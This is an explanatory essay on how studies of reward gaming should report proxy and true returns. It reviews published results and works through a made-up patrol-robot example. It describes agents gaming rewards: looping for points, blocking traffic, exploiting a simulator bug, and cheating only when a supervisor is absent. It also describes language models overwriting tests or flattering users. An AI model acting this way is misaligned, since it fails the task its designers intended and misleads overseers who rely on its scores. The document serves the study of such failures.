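# What a reward-gaming study should report: proxy return, true return, collisions and revisits

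## Proxy reward, true reward and the gap between them

Reward gaming, also known as reward hacking or specification gaming, occurs when an AI agent scores well under the reward its designers wrote down by failing at the task they had in mind. Measuring it requires two scores for the same behaviour. The proxy reward is the one the agent is given in training or in a test, and the true reward represents what the designers want. The specification gap is the difference between the two scores.

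### Agents, episodes and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. An agent is a program that chooses actions in an environment, such as a game or a simulated street. At each time step it observes the state of the environment, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end condition or a time limit, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode.

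Papers differ on how to take that sum. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the discounted form,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its face value. The value of a policy is then its expected return, the average over the chance events in the environment and in the policy itself. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, train their agents with a discount of 0.99 but leave it out of the environments' own scoring. Undiscounted sums are easier to check against a count of events, since a return of 6 can simply mean six things done, and "return" means the undiscounted sum from here on unless the text says otherwise.

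### Why designers train on a proxy

A designer who could compute the true reward at every step would have little reason to train on a proxy. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives two reasons for using one, which are that it is easier to measure or easier to optimise. Its example of the first is a recommender system meant to improve its users' well-being. Engineers can't measure well-being directly from a web page, so they count clicks or minutes watched.

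Language models raise the same difficulty. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that people's real preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and that properties such as truthfulness are hard to define with a simple algorithm. Developers therefore train against a learned model of human ratings, another AI system's judgements, or an automatic checker such as a set of unit tests for code.

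A reward can also be hard to optimise. An agent rewarded only at the finish line may never get there by chance, so designers reward intermediate progress too, a practice called reward shaping. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) warn in *Specification gaming* that shaping can change which policy is best unless it has a particular mathematical form.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that designers usually picture some ordinary range of behaviour and pick a reward that tracks the goal within it. For example, average vehicle speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. The paper therefore requires a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a "base policy", which represents ordinary behaviour. The definition doesn't limit how far the two rewards may diverge in situations the base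 policy never reaches, and training can push an agent into those situations. It also excludes rewards that were never plausible proxies, such as the true reward with its sign flipped. An agent trained on that reward would do terribly at the real task, but nobody would say it had gamed a proxy.

### Gaming, misspecification and incompetence

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the standard example of a gap between proxy and true reward. OpenAI trained an agent on the in-game score of the boat-racing game CoastRunners, assuming that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats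 and went the wrong way, but its average score was still 20 percent higher than that of human players.

The fault in that case lay in the reward, not the learning algorithm. Krakovna and colleagues observe that someone who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a given reward should see such a result as good news. This also helps to separate gaming from incompetence, because a gaming agent does well on the proxy reward, whereas an incompetent one tends to do badly on both the proxy and the true reward.

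*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) gives a clear example of an incompetent agent. The study placed language models in small grid environments with a visible (proxy) reward and a hidden (true) reward. In a task where the agent must walk to a goal past a tile that may switch it off, GPT-4.1-mini averaged −46.55 on the visible reward and −45.92 on the hidden one. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps and each step reduced the reward by 1, so both averages are close to the −50 of an agent that never reaches the goal. When an agent does this badly on both rewards, a low true return is not evidence of gaming.

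Their results also include a high true return that came from a misunderstanding. On the same task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.27 on the hidden reward, near the maximum, and −1.64 on the visible one. The hidden reward was supposed to detect whether an agent resists being switched off, and this model did not resist. But when Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning, they found that it had mistaken the switch-off tile for an item to collect and walked straight into it, so its high score does not show that it was willing to be switched off.

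A reward is misspecified when it ranks outcomes differently from the true reward, whether or not any agent exploits the difference. Pan and colleagues built nine misspecified proxies across four simulated environments and trained agents of increasing capability on them. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. One of the other four used the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane up a river and shoots at enemies. The proxy rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger agents shot less but survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints, which earn points. Both returns rose, although some agents found a simulator bug that froze the plane in place and used it to collect the proxy reward.

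In a traffic simulation from the same work, the designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller policy networks learned to merge a car from the on-ramp, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp, which let the more numerous cars on the highway travel faster while commute times rose. Both had the same misspecified reward, and only the larger networks gamed it. Gaming is a property of the policy, so a study that demonstrates a flaw in a reward has not yet shown that an agent games it.

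*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as the existence of a state and action for which the proxy reward greatly exceeds the true reward. A proxy can meet this condition before anyone trains an agent on it. Laidlaw and colleagues instead define hacking by its results. In their definition, hacking has occurred when optimising a correlated proxy leaves the true return below that of the base policy, so mediocre performance above that threshold does not count. Their definition is more useful for interpreting experiments, but it requires researchers to choose a base policy and defend the choice.

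### The hidden second score

The usual way to score an agent on a function it cannot see comes from Leike and colleagues, then at the AI company DeepMind. Their suite consists of small gridworlds, environments in which the agent occupies one cell of a grid and moves to adjacent cells. Each has a reward function R, which the agent observes, and a performance function R*, which it does not. If the two functions are identical, the environment poses a robustness problem, because the reward is right and the difficulty is in earning it. If they differ, it poses a specification problem.

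Their "absent supervisor" environment shows that an agent can score well on R and poorly on R* even when the two differ only slightly. The agent gains 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. A shortcut crosses a marked tile, and the agent loses 30 for stepping on that tile if a supervisor is present, which happens in half the episodes at random. The performance function is the same, except that it subtracts the 30 whether or not a supervisor is present. An agent that takes the shortcut only when the supervisor is absent gets the best possible visible return and a poor hidden one. Both learning algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested did this. They also scored high on reward and low on performance in three other specification environments, including a grid version of the boat race.

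The hidden score tests the reward function at least as much as the agent, so the objection that it is unfair to grade an agent on a rule it never saw mostly doesn't apply to measurement. Leike and colleagues concede that the set-up breaks a standard assumption of reinforcement learning and say they chose it deliberately, to show how agents behave when the reward is misspecified. A more practical limit is that R* combines task success and safety in one number. They note that an agent that does nothing, and so does no harm, can score lower on it than one that reaches the goal unsafely.

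Researchers still use these environments, but not always with the same hidden function. In the original suite, R and R* differ in the switch-off task and are the same in "whisky and gold", where a drink worth 5 points makes the agent's later moves mostly random. Çağatan and Zhao keep that division. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reverses it, setting R* equal to R in the switch-off task and subtracting the 5 points in "whisky and gold". Either choice is defensible, but readers cannot tell from an environment's name what the true reward was, so a study has to write it out.

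### What people mean by "reward hacking"

The term "reward hacking" has never had a single meaning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses it for cases where an objective has an easy solution that formally maximises it but perverts the designer's intent. Its example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and covers the mess with something it cannot see through. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) trained an agent in a small version of that situation. Amodei and colleagues distinguished reward hacking from "negative side effects", as when the robot knocks over a vase because the objective does not include vases. Any comparison of true and proxy return will pick up both problems, since both lower true return without lowering proxy return.

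Skalse and colleagues also apply "hackable" to a pair of reward functions, as a formal property that holds or fails before any training. They treat reward tampering, in which the agent corrupts the sensor or memory that produces the reward, as a special case of hacking, and consider the line between tampering and gaming imprecise. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the field by whether the flaw is in the reward signal or in an environment with too few constraints. It calls this boundary fuzzy too, and the distinction matters mainly to whoever has to fix the flaw.

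For language models, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes misspecified-reward exploitation from task gaming. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces behaviour that the developers would rather not have rewarded, such as flattering the user. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task it was given in words, for instance by overwriting the tests its code should pass. The two often coincide, but a model may also learn to cheat without a faulty reward having taught it to. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, calls all cheating on its tasks reward hacking, although the model receives no reward for its scores there, according to a footnote quoted in a comment on the post. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) instead calls such behaviour "deployment-time specification gaming".

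In both senses, what matters for measurement is that the behaviour satisfies a score but fails an intention. The two senses support different conclusions, though. A count of cheated tests is evidence of how a model behaves, but it supports no definite conclusion about the reward that shaped the model without evidence from training. A study should state which of the two it has measured.

### The patrol example

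The following example is made up. Nobody trained these policies, and the figures are calculated from the rules.

A robot patrols a small site with six stations in episodes of 20 steps. The proxy reward is +1 for every entry into a station. The true reward is +1 for the first entry into each station and −2 for each collision. The designer wants the robot to visit all six stations without hitting anything, but the robot's reward comes from door sensors, which register entries but not whether the robot has visited the station before.

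The comparison uses four policies. The patroller visits each station once. The looper steps in and out of a single station for the whole episode, entering it ten times in 20 steps. Nine of those entries are rewarded revisits, meaning entries into a station it has already visited that pay the proxy reward again. The rammer reaches all six stations but collides three times, so its true return is 6 − (3 × 2) = 0. The weak agent reaches only two stations.

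| Policy | Proxy return | True return | Rewarded revisits | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patroller | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Looper | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Rammer | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Weak agent | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

No single column distinguishes all four robots. The patroller and the rammer have the same proxy return. The patroller has the highest true return, but the other three robots' values of 1, 0 and 2 don't show which one was looping, which was crashing and which was merely lost. Revisits identify only the looper, and collisions only the rammer.

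## Why proxy return and true return are reported together

If a study reports only one of the two returns, readers can't tell some very different agents apart. In the patrol example, the rammer looks as good as the patroller on proxy return alone. With true return alone, readers can't tell the looper, which competently pursues the wrong goal, from the weak agent, which can barely find its way around.

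Reporting both returns, written as (proxy, true), distinguishes the four robots: (6, 6) for the patroller, (10, 1) for the looper, (6, 0) for the rammer and (2, 2) for the weak agent. The looper has the highest proxy return and the second-lowest true return, a combination that an incompetent robot would be unlikely to produce. The rammer's collisions ruined its true return, but only a comparison with the patroller, which got the same proxy return without collisions, shows that they did not raise its proxy return.

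Researchers can determine whether a low true return comes from a weak algorithm by training the same algorithm directly on the true reward as a control. Laidlaw and colleagues did this in the traffic simulation with the blocked on-ramp. Policies trained on the proxy had a median true return of about −57,400, while policies trained on the true reward reached about −930 and a policy that imitated ordinary human driving got −2,280. The algorithm could therefore do the task, and the proxy explains the poor result. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ran a similar check after cutting the amount of training to save computing time. Training on the proxy still produced hacking, and training on the true reward still came within a standard deviation of the best achievable return.

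### Reading the two returns jointly

A single pair of proxy and true returns means little without another pair to compare it with, from an earlier point in training, a more capable agent or a reference policy (one whose behaviour the researchers already know).

If both returns rise, the proxy is working as intended over the range tested. A robot that improves from the weak agent's (2, 2) to the patroller's (6, 6) is an example. The agreement may not last, though. When Pan and colleagues trained agents for longer on one of their Atari proxies, both returns rose at first, but then the true return fell while the proxy return kept rising.

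A rising proxy return with a falling true return is the clearest sign of gaming. Moving from the patroller to the looper raises the proxy return by 4 and lowers the true return by 5. Lack of skill can't explain the drop in true return, because the agent got better at earning the proxy reward it was trained on.

When the proxy return rises and the true return stays flat, the interpretation depends on the level of the true return. Suppose the patroller finishes its round in 12 steps and spends the other 8 stepping in and out of the last station. The four extra entries raise its proxy return from 6 to 10, while its true return stays at 6, the maximum. The extra reward is worthless to the designer, but the robot has still done the job. Now suppose a clumsy looper learns to loop faster and goes from five entries to ten. Its true return also stays flat, but at 1, and this robot is gaming the reward.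 A paper that reports a flat true return should therefore give its level and the highest possible value.

When proxy return and true return are both low, the agent is usually incompetent, but this doesn't show that the proxy is safe. In the traffic simulation, only the larger networks learned to block the ramp, so an agent may fail to game a proxy because it isn't yet capable enough.

The true return can also fall while the proxy return stays level, as it does in the step from patroller to rammer. People who watch only the proxy will miss this. It is weaker evidence of gaming than a fall in true return that comes with a proxy gain, because the harm may be a side effect that the proxy neither rewards nor punishes.

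### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues turned disagreement between two rewards into a formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

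If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ the true reward, the two strict inequalities mean that moving from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

The patroller and the looper meet the condition because the looper has a higher proxy return (10 against 6) but a lower true return (1 against 6). So do the weak agent and the looper (2 < 10 on the proxy, 2 > 1 on the true reward) and the weak agent and the rammer (2 < 6 and 2 > 0). The patroller and the rammer do not meet it because they tie on the proxy, even though the rammer has a lower true return (0 against 6).

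Skalse and colleagues give an example in which it is harder to guess whether a proxy is hackable. A robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and the true reward is 1 per room. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because the two rewards never rank two choices of rooms in strictly opposite orders. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which has a higher true reward. A proxy that ignores differences in importance can also be either hackable or unhackable. If the proxy gives 1 per room and the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, it is unhackable. If the third room is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the first two rooms above cleaning only the third, which is worth more than both together.

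Harmless pairs like these exist because the robot has only eight policies to choose from. Once it can also choose at random, they almost disappear, and the reason is that return is linear in visits. The visit count F^π(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted if the return is. The expected return is then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F^π(s, a),

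summed over all states and actions. A reward function works like a price list, and a policy's return is the total for everything on its bill.

In the patrol example, suppose the designer notices the looping and cuts the proxy reward for a revisit from 1 to 0.1. The patroller still gets 6 on the proxy, the looper now gets 1 + (9 × 0.1) = 1.9, and an idle robot gets 0. Their true returns are 6, 1 and 0, so both rewards put the three robots in the same order and the repair seems to have worked. Now add a robot that patrols in one episode out of four, at random, and otherwise idles. Its expected return is 1.5 on both rewards. The looper ranks above it on the proxy (1.9 against 1.5) but below it on the true reward (1 against 1.5), so the pair of rewards is still hackable.

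Skalse and colleagues use the same idea in their argument for policies that can remember the past. At the start of each episode, a mixture chooses the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. Both returns increase linearly as λ goes from 0 to 1. Any third policy matches the mixture's proxy return at one value of λ and its true return at another. For the looper, with the patroller as best and the idle robot as worst, these values are about 0.32 and 0.17. For any λ between them, the looper has a higher proxy return than the mixture but a lower true return, so the two rewards conflict. There are no conflicts only if the two values are equal for every policy, and then the two rewards rank all policies identically.

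Their main theorem covers stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, in environments with finitely many states and actions and rewards that depend only on the current step. It assumes nothing else about how the environment works. If a set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent on it, meaning that they rank its policies in the same order. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same return. A set is open, roughly, if one can change the action probabilities of any policy in it slightly in every direction without leaving the set. The set of all stationary policies contains an open set. So does the set of all policies within some fixed margin of the best proxy return, so the theorem still applies when a designer considers only agents that do well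 on the proxy.

To apply the theorem to the patrol example, the state must include which stations the robot has already visited. Otherwise the reward for a first entry would depend on the past.

For a finite set of policies, every reward function has an unhackable, non-trivial and non-equivalent partner, provided that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one straight line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this condition as a correction to the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which required only that at least two policies have different visit counts. A set of two policies, A and B, shows why that was too weak. If one reward function ranks A above B, any other non-trivial reward function either ranks them the same way, and is equivalent, or reverses the ranking, and is hackable.

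Laidlaw and colleagues object that the definition is too restrictive to tell good proxies from bad ones, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call it arguably too strict. It counts conflicts that training would probably never reach, such as behaviour that earns little proxy reward and a great deal of true reward. For example, they note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They also write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

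In an experimental paper, evidence of gaming has to come from the policy that training produced, by comparing its proxy return and true return with those of another policy. A proof that the proxy is hackable adds little, because hackability depends only on which policies exist, and nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable over the set of all stationary policies.

### Nine proxies in four simulators

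Pan and colleagues provided that kind of evidence in four environments: a traffic simulator, a simulated epidemic, the Atari game Riverraid and a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. Later studies have reused several of these environments.

In the traffic simulator, a learned policy sets the acceleration of a few cars among others that drive like humans, either where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. The epidemic simulator uses population data from Austin, Texas. Each day the agent sees test results rather than true infection numbers, then raises, lowers or keeps the current restrictions, which have five levels. The Riverraid agent sees the raw screen and has 18 possible actions. The diabetes agent decides every five minutes how much insulin to give, based on the previous four hours of glucose readings and doses.

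Pan and colleagues sorted their nine proxies into three kinds. A misweighted proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights. An ontological error replaces one quantity with another meant to capture the same idea, such as speed for commute time. A scope error measures the right quantity in too small an area. The table lists all nine proxies and shows whether Pan and colleagues judged that the true return fell, and whether it fell sharply.

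| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | True return fell | Sharp fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises health costs too little | Misweighting | No | No |
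| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk in place of treatment cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true return fell in five cases, and in four of them it fell sharply once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call such a sharp drop a phase transition. They also compared the agents' behavior on either side of the drop. In traffic, the agents went from merging to blocking the ramp. In the epidemic, the larger network imposed restrictions much earlier than the smaller one, when few people were in intensive care.

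Model size was the main measure of capability. The team varied the number of parameters by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, depending on the environment. As a check, they varied three other things, each in one environment:

- More training steps, in Riverraid, eventually raised the proxy return and lowered the true return.
- Finer control over acceleration, in traffic, left the proxy return roughly constant while the true return fell. The team set the resolution by rounding each action to the nearest multiple of a chosen number.
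- Better observation, in the epidemic, came from testing more of the population at random. The proxy return showed no clear change and the true return fell slightly.

The model-size results and the Riverraid run fit the usual pattern of gaming, in which proxy return rises while true return falls. The traffic and epidemic checks fit it less well, since the agents lost true return without clearly gaining proxy return. Better control and better information led to worse outcomes in those checks, but the returns don't show that the proxy rewarded the agents for those outcomes.

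The Riverraid check also conflicts with the summary, which reports no fall in true return for the proxy that undervalues smooth movement. In the plot against training steps, true return falls for the same kind of flaw. The two are consistent only if the summary counts falls caused by larger networks but not those caused by longer training. The figure of five out of nine therefore depends on which kind of capability one varies.

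Pan and colleagues also tested whether automatic detectors could identify bad policies without using their true returns. One of the researchers first labelled each policy as acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true return with those of the others, and the team dropped the ambiguous ones. The detectors then measured how far each remaining policy's actions differed from those of a trusted policy. They scored between 45 and 89 percent, where 50 percent is chance and 100 percent is perfect, and each fell below 60 percent on at least one task. Differences in actions were therefore too unreliable to replace the true return.

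### Why a positive correlation doesn't rule out gaming

Pan and colleagues tested whether gaming occurs only where the proxy was a poor match for the true reward to begin with. For each of two policies, they measured the correlation between proxy return and true return over 30 episodes. One was the policy with the highest proxy return in training, and the other was saved before training was 1 percent complete.

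Most correlations between proxy return and true return were positive, even where the agents gamed the proxy. They were lower after training than before it but still high. The only negative correlation came from the merging task where the proxy used speed in place of commute time, which also showed some of the worst gaming. The pairs with very high correlations showed no gaming.

A policy's proxy and true returns can be positively correlated across episodes even when the policy is gaming the proxy, because correlation doesn't depend on the level of either return. Suppose the looper sometimes bumps into the door frame, and each bump wastes two steps, so it makes one fewer entry. An episode without bumps gives proxy and true returns of (10, 1), an episode with one bump gives (9, −1), and one with two bumps gives (8, −3). The correlation between the two returns is 1, but every episode still has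 a higher proxy return and a lower true return than the patroller's (6, 6).

A paper that reports a correlation should state what it sampled. Pan and colleagues computed the correlation across whole episodes, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues computed it across the rewards of individual states and actions, and a proxy can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The correlation also depends on which situations the policy visits. With only 30 episodes, the estimate is imprecise. On the usual assumptions, a measured correlation of 0.5 would have a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.73.

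### How the choice of true reward creates the gap

In the diabetes task, Pan and colleagues trained the agent to reduce a medical measure of the patient's risk from unhealthy glucose levels. Larger networks lowered this measure more than smaller ones did, but they also gave more insulin. The study counted this as a failure because its true reward was based on the expected cost of treatment.

The stated reason for judging the agents by cost is that a poorer patient may want the cheapest treatment rather than the safest. The calculation prices an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, and the larger network's treatment cost more overall. Different prices could reverse the result without any change in the agent's behaviour. If the study had judged its agents by health, there would be no failure to report,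 because they were trained to improve health and did. The summary gives the task's objective as minimising health risk, which contradicts the text.

Laidlaw and colleagues use the same simulator but reverse the roles, so health risk is the true reward and the proxy prioritizes saving money. Their proxy-trained policy had a median true return of about −599,000, compared with −72,600 for a policy that imitated a standard insulin controller. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also uses cost as the proxy and health as the true reward. The later studies would therefore count an agent as successful if it spent freely to keep the patient healthy, which the 2022 study would count as gaming.

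Health is easier to defend as the true reward, since patients take insulin to stay well, but a designer could reasonably care about cost. The environment's name doesn't tell readers which one a study used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they use the same environments and configurations as Pan and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues, apart from one gridworld, but their diabetes task follows Laidlaw and colleagues' later version, with health as the true reward. They describe the proxy as the cost of insulin and hospital visits, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues mention only insulin.

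The epidemic task raises a milder form of the same question. Its proxy covers health and the economy, and the true reward adds the political cost of restrictions. The larger network kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low by acting early. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would call that good policy, but it becomes a failure once the true reward includes the unrest that might follow when a government imposes restrictions before people see any sign of illness. Including this political cost is sensible, but the size of the failure depends on how much weight the cost is given.

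Riverraid has the reverse problem, in which the returns look fine but some agents are cheating. With the proxy that penalised shooting, both returns generally rose with network size, so Pan and colleagues recorded no fall in true return. Yet a plane that never moves passes no checkpoints, so the agents that used the simulator bug presumably had a high proxy return and a low score. The trend across network sizes hid these agents. A study should report both returns for each trained agent as well as the trend, and researchers should watch some episodes from any agent whose proxy return looks too good.

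### Plots with two axes

Pan and colleagues plot both returns against model size in one chart, with the proxy return on the left axis and the true return on the right. The separate axes are useful because average speed and commute time have different units, and on a shared axis the larger values would make changes in the smaller ones hard to see.

When the two returns are plotted on separate axes, the distance between the curves means nothing. Stretching either axis changes that distance, and shifting either axis moves the point where the curves cross. The range of an axis also affects how steep a fall looks. A drop in true return from 100 to 98 fills the whole height of a chart whose axis runs from 98 to 100, but it is barely visible if the axis starts at 0. A reader can safely take from such a chart the direction in which each return moves and the model size at which it changes direction.

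These charts are much more useful with a horizontal line marking a reference policy's level on the true-return axis and a table of the plotted values. If the reference is ordinary human driving, the line shows whether a fall in true return ends above that level or far below it, which are different findings. The table lets readers redraw the chart or compute differences and ratios. When both rewards share a unit, as in the patrol example or the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues, a single axis is better.

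### Justifying the true reward

A paper that reports a gap between proxy and true return has to persuade readers that its "true reward" deserves the name. The first step is to give the full formula, including its weights, units and any prices, rather than a one-line description. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the true reward in traffic as a short average commute, whereas *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* lists commute time, acceleration and the distance between cars. A policy that shortens commutes by braking hard could look good under the first description and bad under the second.

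The authors should then say whose interests the formula represents and why those interests outrank what the proxy measures. For the diabetes task, they would have to explain why a patient, a hospital or an insurer would prefer a cheaper treatment to a safer one. They should also publish each component of the score separately, which here would be the average health risk, the units of insulin and the number of emergency visits. Readers who disagree with the weights can then apply their own. If a reasonable change of weights removes the gap, the authors should report that next to the result.

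Some true rewards are themselves proxies. In an experiment with language models, Laidlaw and colleagues used a small learned model of human preferences as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. They didn't train a policy on the larger model because they found that a policy could hack it too with enough training. The larger model can still help check policies trained on the smaller one. A paper that uses such a reward should state how far the authors trust it and whether any agent had the chance to train on it.

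Researchers should choose the true reward before they see what the trained agent does, and say that they did. Because return can be written as a sum over visits, any two policies with different visit counts can be ranked in either order by some choice of reward function. A researcher who picks the true reward afterwards can therefore make almost any trained agent look like a failure.

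## How to express the gap as a number

The simplest way to summarize two returns is to subtract one from the other. Papers from 2026 do this in at least four ways, and the choice among them can change the size of the gap, its sign and even whether there is one.

### Four formulas

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the gap for a whole policy. If Ĵ(π) is the expected proxy return of policy π and J(π) is its expected true return, then

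g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π).

A positive gap means that the proxy overrates the policy. Wang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order and for one output at a time. When a language model answers a prompt x with an output y, their gap is

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y),

where r* is the true reward and r̃ the proxy, so an overrated answer has a negative gap.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* works step by step. It takes the difference between the proxy reward R̂ and the true reward R* for each state s and action a, drops the sign, and averages over the states and actions that the policy visits:

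L(π) = E |R̂(s, a) − R*(s, a)|.

Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, drops the sign only after scoring a complete run. For a run τ, the gap is

Δ(τ) = |ω(e) − ω(q)|,

where e holds the evaluator's scores, q holds the true quality of the result, and ω is a rule that combines several scores, such as correctness and novelty, into one number.

On the four patrol robots, these formulas agree apart from sign and scale. The signed gap g is 0 for the patroller, 9 for the looper, 6 for the rammer and 0 for the weak agent. The mean absolute difference L is 0, 0.45, 0.3 and 0, which is g divided by the 20 steps. They match because the patrol proxy reward is never lower than the true reward on any step, so no differences cancel when g is summed.

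Now suppose the door sensors at three of the six stations are broken. A robot enters all six stations and then re-enters a working one three times. Its proxy return is 3 + 3 = 6 and its true return is also 6, so the formulas of Wahi and Akhbari both give 0. But the proxy reward was 1 too low on three steps and 1 too high on three others, so the step-by-step formula gives L = 6/20 = 0.3.

Errors can also cancel between episodes. Suppose a robot spends half its episodes visiting only the three stations with broken sensors, for a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 3. In the other half, it steps into one working station four times, for a proxy return of 4 and a true return of 1. The signed gaps of −3 and +3 average to 0, while Akhbari's formula gives 3 in every episode. His formula does let errors cancel between objectives. If an evaluator overrates correctness by 2 and underrates novelty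 by 2, and ω weights them equally, the gap is 0.

Dropping the sign of the gap keeps some positive and negative errors from canceling, but it hides whether the evaluator overrated or underrated a run, which matters for gaming. Akhbari warns that a system that produces many runs and keeps the best-scoring one will tend to keep a run that the evaluator overrates. Suppose every run is equally good and the evaluator is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average signed gap is 0 for a single run but 0.998 for the best-scoring of ten, because at least one of the ten almost always has an error of +1. The absolute gap is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't show this effect.

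None of the four formulas measures how well the agent does its job. An idle robot and the patroller both have a gap of 0. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* gives minimising L(π) as the goal of its training method, which a patrol robot could achieve perfectly by never moving.

### Units and offsets

Wahi restricts the signed gap to rewards with a declared common scale, and the patrol example shows why. Multiplying the proxy reward by 10 greatly changes the gap, even though the same robot still scores higher on the proxy, and by the same proportion.

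| Robot | Gap | Gap with proxy × 10 | Gap with proxy × 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patroller | 0 | 54 | −5.4 |
| Looper | 9 | 99 | 0 |
| Rammer | 6 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Weak agent | 0 | 18 | −1.8 |

With the larger unit, the honest patroller has a gap of 60 − 6 = 54, six times the looper's original gap. With the smaller unit, the looper's gap is 1 − 1 = 0, so it no longer shows the looper's gaming. The ranking of the robots also depends on the unit. If the multiplier is a, the looper's gap is 10a − 1 and the rammer's is 6a, so the rammer has the larger gap whenever a is below 0.25. Taking absolute values makes this worse, because the patroller's gap of −5.4 in the last column becomes 5.4, the largest there.

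Offsets cause a similar problem. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. It ranks every output correctly, so choosing outputs by proxy score does no harm, but the gap is never zero. In the patrol example, a bonus of 1 point per step would give every robot 20 extra points, so the patroller would have a gap of 20.

Adding or removing a constant reward at every step is harmless only if all episodes have the same length. Çağatan and Zhao trained small language models in Island Navigation, a gridworld where each step deducts 1 point and stepping into water ends the episode. The models apparently mistook the water for the goal, and training reinforced the mistake because drowning early lost fewer points than wandering for 50 steps. Removing the step penalty as a constant offset would therefore change the task.

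### Reference policies as a scale

Two policies of known behaviour can provide a common scale for the proxy and the true reward. One of them marks 0 and the other marks 1, and the normalised return of a policy π is

N(π) = (J(π) − J(low)) / (J(high) − J(low)).

The same formula, with proxy returns in place of true returns, gives the normalised proxy return. Multiplying a reward by a positive number a and adding b to every episode's return doesn't change the normalised return, because b cancels in both differences and a cancels in the division.

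Rescaling each return so that the idle robot scores 0 and the patroller scores 1 removes the units. On this scale, the looper scores 10/6 = 1.67 on the proxy and 1/6 = 0.17 on the true reward, so it earned 67 percent more proxy reward than the patroller while doing a sixth of the work. The rammer scores 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, and the weak agent scores 0.33 on both.

The scores depend on the references. If the weak agent, rather than the idle robot, defines a score of 0, the looper scores 2 and −0.25. If the low reference is a good robot that visits five stations, with returns of (5, 5), the looper scores 5 and −4. The looper's behaviour is the same in every case, but the difference between its two scores grows from 1.5 to 2.25 to 9 as the references move closer together. A small denominator also magnifies sampling error in the reference returns, so the references should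 be far apart.

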